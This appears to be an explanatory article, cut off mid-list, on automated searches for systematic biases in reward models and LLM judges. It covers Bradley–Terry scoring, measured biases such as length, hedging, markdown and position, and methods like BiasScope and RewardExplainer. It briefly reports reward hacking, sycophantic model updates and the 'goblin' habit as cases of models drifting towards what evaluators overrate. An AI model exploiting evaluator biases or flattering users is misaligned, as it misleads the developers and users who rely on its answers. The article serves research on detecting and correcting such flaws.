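# Automated search for systematic biases in LLM judges and reward models

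## Reward models, LLM judges and how their biases were tested before

Developers of large language models (LLMs) need to grade far more answers than people can read, so they have other models do much of the grading. Models that score or compare answers are called evaluators, and two kinds are in wide use. Reward models give each answer a number, while LLM judges are general-purpose language models prompted to give a verdict. Some of their mistakes are systematic. For example, an evaluator may give higher marks to answers that have bold headings or sound confident, whether or not those answers are better. For years researchers looked for such patterns one at a time, each starting from a guess. Since early 2026 several groups have automated the search. A language model makes the guesses, other models write the tests, and the results are used to choose the next guesses.

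### Two kinds of evaluator

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the answer that a person (or another model) liked better. The usual way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting the winner of a paired comparison. In the notation of *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), slightly simplified, the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ on prompt q is

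p(y₁ beats y₂ | q) = σ( r(q, y₁) − r(q, y₂) ),

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose one answer scores 3.0 and the other 2.0. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 0 gives 50%. Training adjusts the model until these predictions fit the labels as well as possible.

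The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. A score of 3.0 means nothing by itself, and adding ten points to every answer's score would change no prediction, so tests for bias compare the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The formula also shows how much a bias changes the predictions. If bold headings add one point regardless of content, and only one of two equally good answers has them, the predicted chance that it is preferred rises from 50% to 73%.

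Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that shapes a chatbot's manner. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of many sampled answers and to filter training data.

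An LLM judge doesn't need separate preference training. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish between pairwise comparison, where the judge picks the better of two answers, and scoring, where it rates a single answer. Judges rank models on benchmarks, help to build new benchmarks and sort training data. Some developers also use judges' verdicts as training rewards, so a judge can serve as a reward model.

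### Bias and random error

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge's bias as a systematic, non-random tendency that makes its assessments deviate from an objective standard. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) similarly defines a reward model's bias as a consistent and undesirable preference, and neither definition counts an isolated error as a bias.

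Some arithmetic shows why the difference between random error and systematic bias matters. Suppose model A's answers are better than model B's in 60% of comparisons. If a judge gives the wrong verdict at random one time in ten, A wins 58% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), and with enough comparisons the ranking will still be correct. Now suppose the judge makes no random errors but always picks the formatted answer when two answers are close in quality, and only B formats its answers. If the answers are close in a quarter of the comparisons A should win, A wins only 45% and ranks below B, and more comparisons make this wrong ranking look more certain.

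An evaluator's biases matter more when a model is trained against it. Random errors push the model in different directions on different answers, but a bias pushes it in the same direction at every update, so the model drifts towards whatever the evaluator overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means optimising an imperfect measure of quality until real quality suffers.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward bias that affected a production model. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.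 During training, however, mentions increased at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. The habit did little harm, but it is wasteful to look for a faulty reward only after the trained model misbehaves. Wang and colleagues want to find such preferences in the reward model before anyone trains against it.

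### How large the known biases are

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one built on DeBERTa. To measure length bias, it used school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 170 words, an incorrect one of similar length, and a version of the correct one padded to about 480 words. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, padded or not, but none of the five did. The DeBERTa model favoured the padded answers, while several of the newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the earlier preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

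Hedging also had a large effect. When the correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues object that the hedge often dropped a correct answer below an incorrect one, though they grant that a hedged correct answer arguably deserves a slightly lower score than a direct one.

The test for sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, used only questions that a reward model had already got right, and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models sided with the user in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases. The DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but one of the recent models reached 58.3%, so newer models are not reliably less sycophantic. Moving the correct option around a multiple-choice list shifted results by 2% to 28%. A fifth effect, a preference for the writing style of particular language models,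 was present but weak, with correlations averaging around 0.1. Nearly all of these results come from questions with checkable answers. The paper acknowledges that it is harder to measure how the same reward models behave on essays or advice.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five LLM judges, all models from 2025 or earlier, on pairs of answers that should tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the suspect feature minus the share against it, so 0 means no lean and 1 means the judge always favours the feature. Formatting produced by far the biggest scores. When the same content was shown in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) and in plain prose, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 in favour of markdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3-70B 0.40 and GPT-4o only 0.10. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, against 73% to 97%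 for the four judges other than GPT-4o, which suggests that the judges' lean may not be explained just by markdown being easier to read. Two annotators are very few, though the gap is wide.

Among the judges, Llama and both Gemini models favoured padded answers (0.24 to 0.44), GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter ones.

Position bias, the habit of favouring whichever answer comes first, was once the standard example of a judge's bias. Soumik measured it at 0.04 or less for every judge and calls it negligible, but the test made the right verdict easy by showing the judge the same answer twice and allowing a tie. Soumik also ran each comparison of real pairs from the MT-Bench benchmark in both orders, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. For Claude Sonnet 4, the result was a tie 32.8% of the time. Some of those must be genuine ties,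 but order still appears to decide a fair number of close comparisons.

### Testing from a list

All of these measurements tested for a bias that someone already suspected. The most systematic example is CALM, a framework by Ye and colleagues that covers twelve named biases. For each bias, CALM alters either one of the answers or the judge's instructions and checks whether the verdict changes. Another language model often does the rewriting, following written guidelines. The main measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the alteration. The table gives the range across six judges from 2024. Three of the biases needed other measures.

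| Bias | What the test does | Result across six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Swaps the order of the answers | 0.566–0.832 |
| Verbosity | Lengthens an answer without improving it | 0.884–0.977 |
| Compassion-fade | Shows the names of well-known models | 0.835–0.877 |
| Bandwagon | Tells the judge that most people prefer one answer | 0.610–0.791 |
| Distraction | Adds an irrelevant detail | 0.713–0.878 |
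| Fallacy-oversight | Puts faulty logic into the reasoning | 0.917–0.985 |
| Authority | Adds a fake citation | 0.662–0.865 |
| Sentiment | Rewrites an answer in an emotional tone | 0.651–0.804 |
| Diversity | Attributes an answer to a member of a social group | 0.679–0.914 |
| Chain-of-thought | Asks the judge to reason before deciding | Accuracy 0.560–0.745 |
| Self-enhancement | Compares a judge's marks for its own answers with other models' marks for them | Gap of 1.2–16.1% |
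| Refinement-aware | Reveals that an answer is a revised version | Gap of 1.2–5.8% |

These rates are easy to misread, because a judge may also give a different verdict when nothing has changed. Ye and colleagues therefore ran the unaltered comparisons twice and reported how often the verdicts matched. GPT-4-Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts when a fake citation was added and 85.6% when the same question was repeated, so what looks like a moderate bias towards authority is nearly all noise. ChatGPT kept 66.2% with the fake citation and 90.6% without, a difference too big to put down to chance. The robustness rate also doesn't show the direction of a bias, since it counts a verdict that moves towards the longer answer the same as one that moves away from it.

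A list like this makes judges comparable, and anyone can rerun it on a new model, but it cannot find a bias that nobody wrote down. Nobody writing such a list in 2024 would have thought to include goblins. The twelve biases also leave out markdown formatting, which had the largest effect in Soumik's measurements, and hedging, which greatly reduced the reward models' accuracy.

Testers can miss even a well-known bias if it isn't on the list of biases they check for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. Sycophancy was already well known, and people at OpenAI had discussed the risk. The company's pre-launch evaluations looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy.

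One way around the problem is to correct an evaluator without naming its biases. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) does this by adjusting a judge's stated confidence across many groups of answers at once, including groups that nobody has specified. This may improve the verdicts, but it does not give developers a description of the biases that they could read and act on. The automated searches aim to provide that description.

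### From hand-written tests to a loop

The searches build on older work on testing language software. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method in which people use a grid to come up with tests. The rows are abilities, such as handling negation or names. The columns are three types of test: simple cases with known answers, edits that should leave the output unchanged, and edits that should move it in a known direction. One test swapped place names, which should not affect whether a program classifies a sentence as positive or negative, but the swap changed a commercial system's output 20.8% of the time. CALM's alterations apply the same type of test to judges. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. But people still had to think of every test, and Ribeiro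 and colleagues describe their list of abilities as a non-exhaustive starting point.

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, which uses GPT-3 to write many of the tests. The user starts with a handful of tests on one topic. GPT-3 writes dozens of similar ones, and the program runs them on the model under test and shows the user those that came closest to exposing a failure. The user keeps the valid ones, which go into the prompt for the next batch. One participant started with "This is not good", which a sentiment classifier handled correctly, and eventually reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which it rated positive with 94% confidence. Experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. People with no technical background found about ten times as many as with a tool that required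 them to write the tests themselves.

The human in AdaTest had one duty that is hard to hand over. GPT-3 proposed, for example, that a classifier should not label "I am tired of being silenced" as negative. The sentence is negative, the classifier was right, and the user threw the test out. A fully automatic search needs something else to decide when the model under test is wrong. Where AdaTest collected individual failing sentences, the new searches also look for a general description, an attribute such as "ends with a summary" that an answer either has or lacks. With the evaluator under examination as the target, the loop in outline runs as follows:

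1. **Propose.** A language model studies answers that the target has graded and suggests attributes that the target may be overrating.
2. **Write tests.** A language model edits answers to add or remove one attribute and leaves the rest alone as far as it can.
3. **Measure.** The target grades the edited answers, and the program works out how much the attribute changed the score or the verdict. A reference standard, such as a labelled correct answer or a second judge, decides whether the change was a mistake.
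4. **Select.** The program keeps the attributes that did best and drops the others.
5. **Vary.** A language model uses the survivors to come up with new candidates, which go back to step 2. One such pass is a round.
6. **Validate.** The program tests the remaining attributes on fresh prompts, to weed out any that got through by luck.

The two main examples, both from February 2026, carry out these steps differently. Lai and colleagues built BiasScope for LLM judges and use labelled correct answers to decide when the target is wrong. Wang and colleagues search reward models and use a second LLM judge to make that decision.

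## Deciding which preferences count as biases

A reward model can be right to favour bold headings, since headings make some answers easier to follow. Any useful evaluator must reward some attributes. To identify biases, a search therefore needs a reference standard as well as evidence of what raises the evaluator's score. The standard can be a second judge, a set of labelled correct answers, a written specification or human ratings, and the choice affects which biases the search can find.

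### A second judge

Wang and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their reference judge, as a cheaper stand-in for people. They compare its preferences with the target's on counterfactual pairs, which are two answers to one prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the attribute under test. Write y⁺ for the answer with attribute A, y⁻ for the answer without it, and r(q, y), as before, for the reward model's score. The target's bias strength is the average gap in score:

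R(A) = E[ r(q, y⁺) − r(q, y⁻) ].

Here E is the average over all prompts q in a chosen set and all the pairs written for each prompt. The reference judge gives only a verdict on each pair, so its preference takes the form of a win rate:

J(A) = E[ j(q, y⁺, y⁻) ],

where j is 1 if the judge prefers the answer with the attribute, 0 if it prefers the answer without, and 0.5 for a tie. Wang and colleagues count A as a bias of the target if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. In words, adding the attribute must raise the target's score on average, and the judge must on average prefer the answer without it.

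The same test covers attributes that the target wrongly penalizes. If a reward model penalizes hedged answers, the searcher can define the attribute as "contains no hedge", which reverses the sign of R(A) and turns J(A) into 1 − J(A). Both averages depend on which prompts are used. Wang and colleagues' target rewards lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of requests. This is one reason they search one topic at a time.

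In an appendix they set out another definition, which needs no edited answers. Take the answers that language models happen to write, average the scores of those that have the attribute, and subtract the average score of those that lack it:

E over q of [ E( r(q, y) | y has A ) − E( r(q, y) | y lacks A ) ].

Wang and colleagues call this definition natural but did not use it, because the averages are hard to estimate when few answers contain the attribute. Of the 17 candidates that reached their final test, five appeared in 0.0% of the ordinary answers they checked, including triple spaces between words and the closing phrase "Hope this helps!", so one of the two averages would have had no answers in it. Ordinary answers also differ in many ways at once. If answers with headings tend to be longer, the difference between the averages includes the effect of length as well as the effect of headings.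 Edited pairs reduce both problems, but they may test the target on text that a model in training would never write. Wang and colleagues concede that such a model might never learn some of the biases they found.

The two-part criterion misses some preferences that most people would call biases. If the judge is indifferent to an attribute, J(A) is 0.5 and the attribute fails the second condition, however much the target rewards it. For example, a judge might well declare a tie between two good answers when only one mentions a goblin. The criterion also misses preferences that are in the right direction but far too strong. Suppose the judge slightly favours answers with a worked example, so that J(A) is 0.55, while the target gives them three extra points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with the example would have a 95% chance of beating an equally good one without it, but the search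 would still discard the attribute.

Strictly speaking, a preference that meets the criterion is only a disagreement between the target and the judge. Wang and colleagues point out that the same set-up can compare any two models, even if neither is better. The disagreement counts as an error by the target only if we trust the judge. Trusting the judge is usually easy, since hardly anyone wants triple spaces. But another of the 17 candidates, found on prompts from believers in conspiracy theories, was the suggestion to speak with a mental health professional if the topic causes distress. The reward model seemed to favor this advice and the judge to disfavor it, and it isn't obvious that the reward model was wrong.

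### Preferences that the target and the judge share

The more serious weakness arises when the reference judge shares the target's bias. Suppose a search tests bold headings on five short factual questions, where a heading adds nothing. The table gives invented results for one target and two possible reference judges.

| Pair | Change in target's score with headings | Verdict of judge P | Verdict of judge Q |
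|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | R(A) = +0.5 | J(A) = 0.1 | J(A) = 0.7 |

With judge P as the reference, headings count as a bias because the target's value of 0.5 is above 0 and J(A) is 0.1, below the threshold of 0.5. Judge Q also prefers headings, so with Q as the reference J(A) is 0.7 and the search discards the candidate, even though the target is just as biased. More test pairs would not help, because they would only make the estimate of 0.7 more precise.

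Soumik's measurements suggest that this can happen with real judges. Claude Sonnet 4's bias score of 0.68 in favour of markdown corresponds to a J(A) of 0.84, with ties counted as half. A search that used this model as its reference judge on similar pairs could not report markdown as a bias of any target. Wang and colleagues used a later Claude model, which may favour markdown less. But their target rewards bold text, and in a case like this the result depends entirely on the judge's own preference.

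A person then reviews the surviving candidates and removes any that people would not find undesirable. This catches false alarms, but it can't recover a shared preference, because the search has already dropped it, and the results don't show that it is missing.

LLM judges can share a bias, and a search that uses one judge as the reference for testing another can then miss it. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had people and LLM judges compare stories by reasoning models, which work through a task at length before they answer, with stories by models that don't. People preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, while the combined LLM evaluator preferred it in 59 of 60 pairs. Each of the five judge set-ups behind that evaluator chose the reasoning model in 87.4% to 98.8% of the comparisons that were not ties, so testing one against another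 would have shown agreement. The same kind of evaluator had agreed strongly with human ratings in an earlier setting, so a reference judge that people have checked on older models' writing may still be unreliable on newer models' writing.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared individual errors by LLM judges and decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of evaluator. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, one decision model made 92 errors, and three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 55.8% of their verdicts on those items, against a baseline of 27.5%. Pooling the judges did little to help, since their median verdict matched another decision model's wrong answer on 73 of that model's 84 most confident errors. Some of this overlap may come from hard or badly labelled items rather than a common bias, but the judges on a panel are clearly not independent.

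Wang and colleagues expect the choice of reference judge to matter little, provided the model is capable and aligned enough, but evidence from a related task suggests otherwise. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a second model audit a first model's reasoning and then give the final verdict, using nine models and four biases. GPT-4o was the best auditor for three of the biases, including deference to authority, and GLM-5 was the best for sycophancy. Models that resisted a bias were not necessarily good at catching it in others. Kimi-K2.5 resisted several of the biases best when it judged alone, but it was a weak auditor of Qwen2.5-72B. Auditing another model's reasoning differs from comparing two answers, so the result may not fully carry over, but it does suggest running a search with more than one reference judge and looking at the candidates on which the judges differ.

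### Labelled correct answers

Lai and colleagues avoid the second judge. Their BiasScope works on pairs in which one answer is known to be right and the other wrong. A language model rewrites the wrong answer so that it shows the candidate attribute, and leaves the right answer alone. The target then chooses between them. Its error rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the wrong answer:

Err = (pairs in which the target picks the wrong answer) / (all pairs).

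The candidate counts as a bias if Err is higher on the rewritten pairs than on the originals. If a judge picks the wrong answer in 40 of 100 original pairs and in 47 after the rewriter has made the wrong answers sound more novel, the search records a bias towards novelty. (Any rise is enough under this rule, and whether a rise of seven could be luck is a matter for significance tests.)

Lai and colleagues chose JudgeBench for the final check. It is a set of questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code with objective labels. They avoided datasets labelled by preference because those labels could be biased themselves, for example towards longer answers. Errors on JudgeBench are identified without relying on another model's judgement, so the check would still detect a preference shared by every LLM judge, provided it led the target to wrong answers.

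The rule applies only to tasks with a checkable answer. It can't be used to determine whether a judge overrates flowery openings in condolence letters, because no label marks the right letter. A search could still find that the judge overrates flowery openings on mathematics questions, but applying that finding to letters would be an extrapolation.

The rule also misses weak biases, even on questions with definite answers. Suppose an evaluator scores every right answer two points above the wrong one and adds half a point for a closing summary. Adding a summary to the wrong answer narrows the gap to 1.5 points without changing any verdict, so the error rate stays the same. But between two equally good answers, the half point raises the predicted chance of winning from 50% to 62%, and a model trained on these scores would earn it every time it added a summary. Wang and colleagues' R(A) would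 be 0.5, revealing the preference.

An unchanged error rate is poor evidence that a very weak judge has no bias, because a judge that is already guessing has few correct verdicts to lose. Qwen2.5-1.5B was wrong on 54.5% of the original coding pairs, slightly worse than a coin toss, and on 54.1% after the search added biases to them. Lai and colleagues observe that the added biases have less effect on models whose error rate was already high.

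A label also doesn't fully identify the cause of an error. If a judge chooses a wrong answer because its working is clear, the verdict is certainly a mistake, but a judge that moderately favors clear working may still be better overall than one that doesn't favor it at all. In that case, the search has found an attribute that the judge weights too heavily relative to correctness, and removing the preference altogether would be the wrong fix.

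### Relations derived from a specification

Sometimes nobody knows what score an answer deserves, but everyone can say how the score should move after a certain edit. Metamorphic testing, which three software researchers proposed in 1998, builds tests from such expectations. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives a toy example: a number and its negative must have the same square, so a program that returns different squares for 7 and −7 has a fault, and the tester needn't know that the answer is 49. A metamorphic relation has the form

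input relation ⇒ output relation.

A test can specify one relation between two inputs and another between the program's two outputs. It fails when the inputs satisfy the first relation but the outputs don't satisfy the second. Two of CheckList's three types of test have this form.

For an evaluator, the relations come from the specification of what it should reward. Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level, and the answer is "100 °C". The tester adds a sentence saying that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. If a specification defines concision as giving what the user asked for and nothing more, the longer answer must score lower on concision. If it defines coverage as mentioning relevant conditions and exceptions, the longer answer may score higher on coverage, and certainly shouldn't score lower:

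y′ = y plus an unrequested but relevant detail ⇒ concision(y′) < concision(y) and coverage(y′) ≥ coverage(y).

So a one-point rise after this edit is a fault in a concision score but correct in a coverage score. To separate length from content, the tester can instead add a sentence that only repeats the answer. The coverage score should then stay the same, and a rise would suggest a bias towards length. Many reward models produce a single score for "overall quality", and the tester can't say how either edit should change it unless the specification also states how much weight to give concision relative to coverage.

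Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier work on language software. One is that adding spaces to a text should not change the output. Applied to a reward model, that relation could have revealed the preference for triple spaces without a reference judge. Such relations also detect biases that Wang and colleagues' criterion misses when the judge has no preference, because any consistent reward for an irrelevant edit violates them.

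Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests with 36 of the relations on three language models, and on average 18% of the tests failed. They examined 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. The rest were false alarms, for instance because the edit had accidentally changed the meaning or because two outputs that looked different were both acceptable. The study tested models on tasks such as sentiment analysis, not as evaluators, but a search that edits answers automatically runs the same risk.

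Metamorphic testing can check how an evaluator scores essays and advice, which have no labelled answers, but only if the specification is definite enough to imply a relation that the scores should satisfy. Passing is also weak evidence of the evaluator's quality, because an evaluator that gave every answer seven out of ten would satisfy every relation that requires equal scores.

### Human ratings

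Since evaluators mostly stand in for people, the obvious standard is what people prefer. *Auditing the Judge* introduces HUB-J, a framework that starts with comparisons decided by both people and an LLM judge. It looks for biases where the two disagree and measures those biases where they agree.

HUB-J derives human-readable bias factors from cases where people prefer one answer and the judge prefers the other, because something about the judge's choice may have misled it. But two such answers usually differ in many ways, so the disagreement alone doesn't show how much any one feature contributed. To measure that, HUB-J takes comparisons on which the judge and people agreed, modifies the input in a controlled way and records how the judge's decisions change. If both chose the first answer but the judge switches to the second once it has bold headings, the headings are the likely cause. Calling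 the switch a mistake also assumes that people would still prefer the first answer, which is unknown unless they rate the edited version too.

HUB-J then uses the measured strengths to correct the judge. A regression estimates how much each factor contributes to a verdict, and the correction subtracts that contribution without retraining the judge. As an invented example, suppose a judge gives an answer with headings a 60% chance of being the better one. That is 0.41 in log-odds, the scale on which the Bradley–Terry formula adds up scores. If headings are worth 0.5 on that scale, the corrected value is −0.09, or about 48%, and the verdict flips. *Auditing the Judge* reports that HUB-J found both known and new factors, that models differed in how susceptible they were, and that the correction consistently reduced the decision flips caused by bias. This type of correction cannot remove a bias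 that the search missed.

Human ratings can also show when a judge's preference is right in direction but too strong. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, defines length bias as the judge's rate of choosing the longer answer minus the human rate. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time and the judge 75%, the bias is 15 points. In Soumik's small human check, people chose markdown 57% of the time, and four of the judges chose it 16 to 40 points more often than people did. Wang and colleagues' criterion would find no bias if this human rate were used as J(A), because 0.57 is above 0.5.

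Human annotation is slow and expensive, so Wang and colleagues used a model instead. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a separate regression correction for judges that assess feedback on faulty Python programs. The correction needed about 200 person-hours of annotation for five datasets and reduced the largest error to 1.2%. That much annotation is practical for one narrow task, but people could hardly judge every attribute in a search that tests hundreds of them on fresh pairs.

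People also disagree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined LLM judges of code summaries and of commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to a change. Researchers usually pool several raters' labels into one and measure how well a judge agrees with it. The paper finds that where the raters disagree, this practice often makes LLM judges appear to match or surpass people. A bias search should therefore keep the individual ratings. If half the raters like headings and half don't, a judge that always rewards headings is biased against half its users, but the pooled labels won't show this.

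The main objection to a human standard is that human raters have biases too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as LLM judges. A search that relied on such raters would not flag a judge that rewards fake references, for the same reason that judge Q did not flag the target that favored headings. It can also be hard to say which side is biased. *DSArena* (2026) compared people and LLM judges on 500 pairs of data analyses written by AI agents. People gave more weight to visual presentation, such as the number of figures, while the LLM judges gave more to statistical justification. The judges undervalue figures if human votes are the standard, but people overvalue them if the standard is a specification that puts sound statistics first.

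*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) accepts that some gaps between people and models may reflect human biases, but argues that corrections should still be relative to human preferences if the aim is to match people. That rule is reasonable for tone or layout, where quality depends mostly on what the reader prefers, but it is a poor one for fake references, which a tester can check against the facts.

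Treating human preference as the truth can also penalise a better evaluator. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether an LLM can replace human annotators, simulated the effect of bias in those annotators. When only the humans had a bias, they agreed less with a model that was more accurate than they were, and its chance of passing the test fell from 1.00 to about 0.90. When the model shared the bias, the pass rates were the same as in the basic simulation without it.

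## Where candidate biases come from

A search can check a preference against its reference standard only after a person or a model has put that preference into words. Most searches find candidates by studying the target's behaviour, such as the answers it scored highly or the comparisons it got wrong. One tool, from October 2026, starts instead from the written description of what an evaluator should reward.

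### Answers with high scores

Wang and colleagues start with 20 handwritten topics. Some cover everyday requests, such as debugging Python code or drafting a workplace email. Others seemed likely to produce interesting answers, such as questions about the model's own consciousness or about plausible events that never happened. One LLM generates concrete situations for each topic, and another writes several prompts for each situation. In one prompt about conspiracy theories, the user wants the assistant to agree that the moon rocks were props. Wang and colleagues used invented prompts because they found it hard to sort public collections of real chats into coherent, non-toxic groups that covered enough topics. They acknowledge that the prompts may not match what real users ask.

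Six open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the target scores the answers. Another LLM then sees several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and names features that correlate with the score. Each feature should describe only one thing and be general enough to apply to other prompts.

Wang and colleagues reverse the scores before this LLM sees them. If three answers score 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, the program subtracts each score from the highest, which gives 0, 1.5 and 3.0. The LLM then looks for features that are more common in the low-scoring answers, which are actually the ones the target scored highest. The reversal is meant to steer the LLM towards features that people might dislike. If the LLM sees that an answer has a top score, it may well attribute the score to the answer's merits and call the answer clear or thorough. If the same answer appears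 to have a low score, the LLM has reason to look for faults, such as an invented quotation, and the purpose of the search is to find faults that the target rewards.

The instructions also avoid the word "bias" and don't mention that the purpose is to find flaws in a reward model. LLMs have seen many such flaws described in their training data, so Wang and colleagues thought an LLM that knew the purpose might propose familiar ones, such as length and sycophancy, and produce a less varied list. Repeating the process over many prompts yields roughly 250 candidates, and the search keeps 64 distinct ones for its first round.

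Because the candidates come from actual answers, the search can pick up features that nobody would think to list. The candidate preference for triple spaces, for example, came from a typo in a single sampled answer. But the search can miss features that the samples don't contain. If none of the six models mentions goblins, goblins are unlikely to be among the first candidates, however strongly the target rewards them. This matters because a model in training can drift towards text that none of the six would write. Some features, such as headings and length, also occur together in the ranked answers, so the LLM may name the wrong one.

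### Explanations of single comparisons

Where that search prompts a general-purpose LLM to guess, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a fairly small model to guess well about one particular reward model. They call this model the explainer. It reads a prompt and two answers, knows which answer the target scored higher, and names attributes that might account for the difference. Training takes three steps:

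1. **Imitate.** GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of answers, and the explainer learns to produce similar ones.
2. **Test.** The explainer makes four attempts at each of 4,000 pairs. A rewriter adds each suggested attribute to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the target scores both edited answers.
3. **Reinforce.** Suggestions that pass in both directions become good examples, and others become bad examples. A training method called direct preference optimisation then makes the explainer more likely to write explanations like the good ones.

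Write y_H for the higher-scoring answer and y_L for the lower-scoring one. An attribute A passes if

r(q, y_L with A added) > r(q, y_L) and r(q, y_H with A removed) < r(q, y_H).

One test prompt was a question about why cattle can fly. The explainer generated the hypothesis that the target gives higher scores to answers that respond directly before giving any context. When the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of a muddled answer, its score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. Removing the direct reply from a better answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. The attribute passed, but it surely deserves a higher score, so an attribute can pass without being a bias.

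He and colleagues measured how often the explanations pass, using 300 new pairs and three attributes for each. On FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, 48.4% of one explainer's suggestions passed in both directions, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o and 21.1% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. Before it had any feedback from FsfairX, the explainer scored 32.3%, slightly below its teacher, so the improvement came from the feedback. More than half of its suggestions still failed, even though any change in the right direction, however small, counts as a pass. The rewriter may have caused some of those failures, but a convincing explanation of why one answer beat another needs testing before anyone relies on it.

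To find biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and kept an attribute only if people preferred the answer that the target scored lower and the attribute passed the test in both directions. GPT-5.5 then merged similar attributes and filtered the results, which left six. The table shows how each would change a simple answer. In the example, a user says that a model's accuracy was 68% and should be around 70% after an update, then asks what to expect. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

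| Attribute | Change to the plain answer |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the figure in a second sentence |
| Polished prestige style | Says "may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
| Contextual mirroring | Opens by restating the user's own figures |
| Scope broadening | Brings up precision and recall, which the user didn't mention |
| Assertive decisiveness | Says "should expect" instead of "can expect" |
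| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Claims 80–90% confidence in the estimate |

Several of these are more specific than the usual names for biases. "Contextual mirroring" is more informative to a developer than "length", although both make the answer longer. The last two seem to conflict, since one makes an answer sound more confident and the other adds a caveat. They may be compatible if the target rewards the precise percentage rather than the doubt. That would be consistent with Fein and colleagues' finding that a vague hedge lowered reward models' scores.

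The human labels are a limited check because, as with HUB-J, a disagreement about a pair of answers doesn't show that people objected to the attribute. If the target rewards polish and people rejected a polished answer because it was wrong, polish would still meet both conditions. The six attributes may also depend heavily on which pairs were sampled, since there were only 50 to start from.

He and colleagues then used the six attributes to retrain the reward model. GPT-4o added one attribute at a time to answers that people had rejected, and a second check kept only the pairs in which the answer people had preferred was still better. They mixed the resulting 775 pairs with an equal number of ordinary preference pairs. As a control, they trained a second copy of the model on the same total amount of ordinary data.

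On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, the retrained model's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But the control reached 76.2%, so the discovered biases can account for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points. They helped more on JudgeBiasBench, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5% and the control reached 70.1%. General accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 63.5% to 62.2%. The same procedure helped a newer Skywork reward model much less: its accuracy on RewardHackBench rose from 76.9% to 78.0%, while its control reached 77.6%.

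### The target's own mistakes

LLM judges can put their reasons into words, and BiasScope makes use of this. Lai and colleagues take their material from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The discovery phase runs as follows:

1. A second LLM, called the teacher, rewrites the worse answer in each pair so that it shows a bias drawn at random from a library of known ones.
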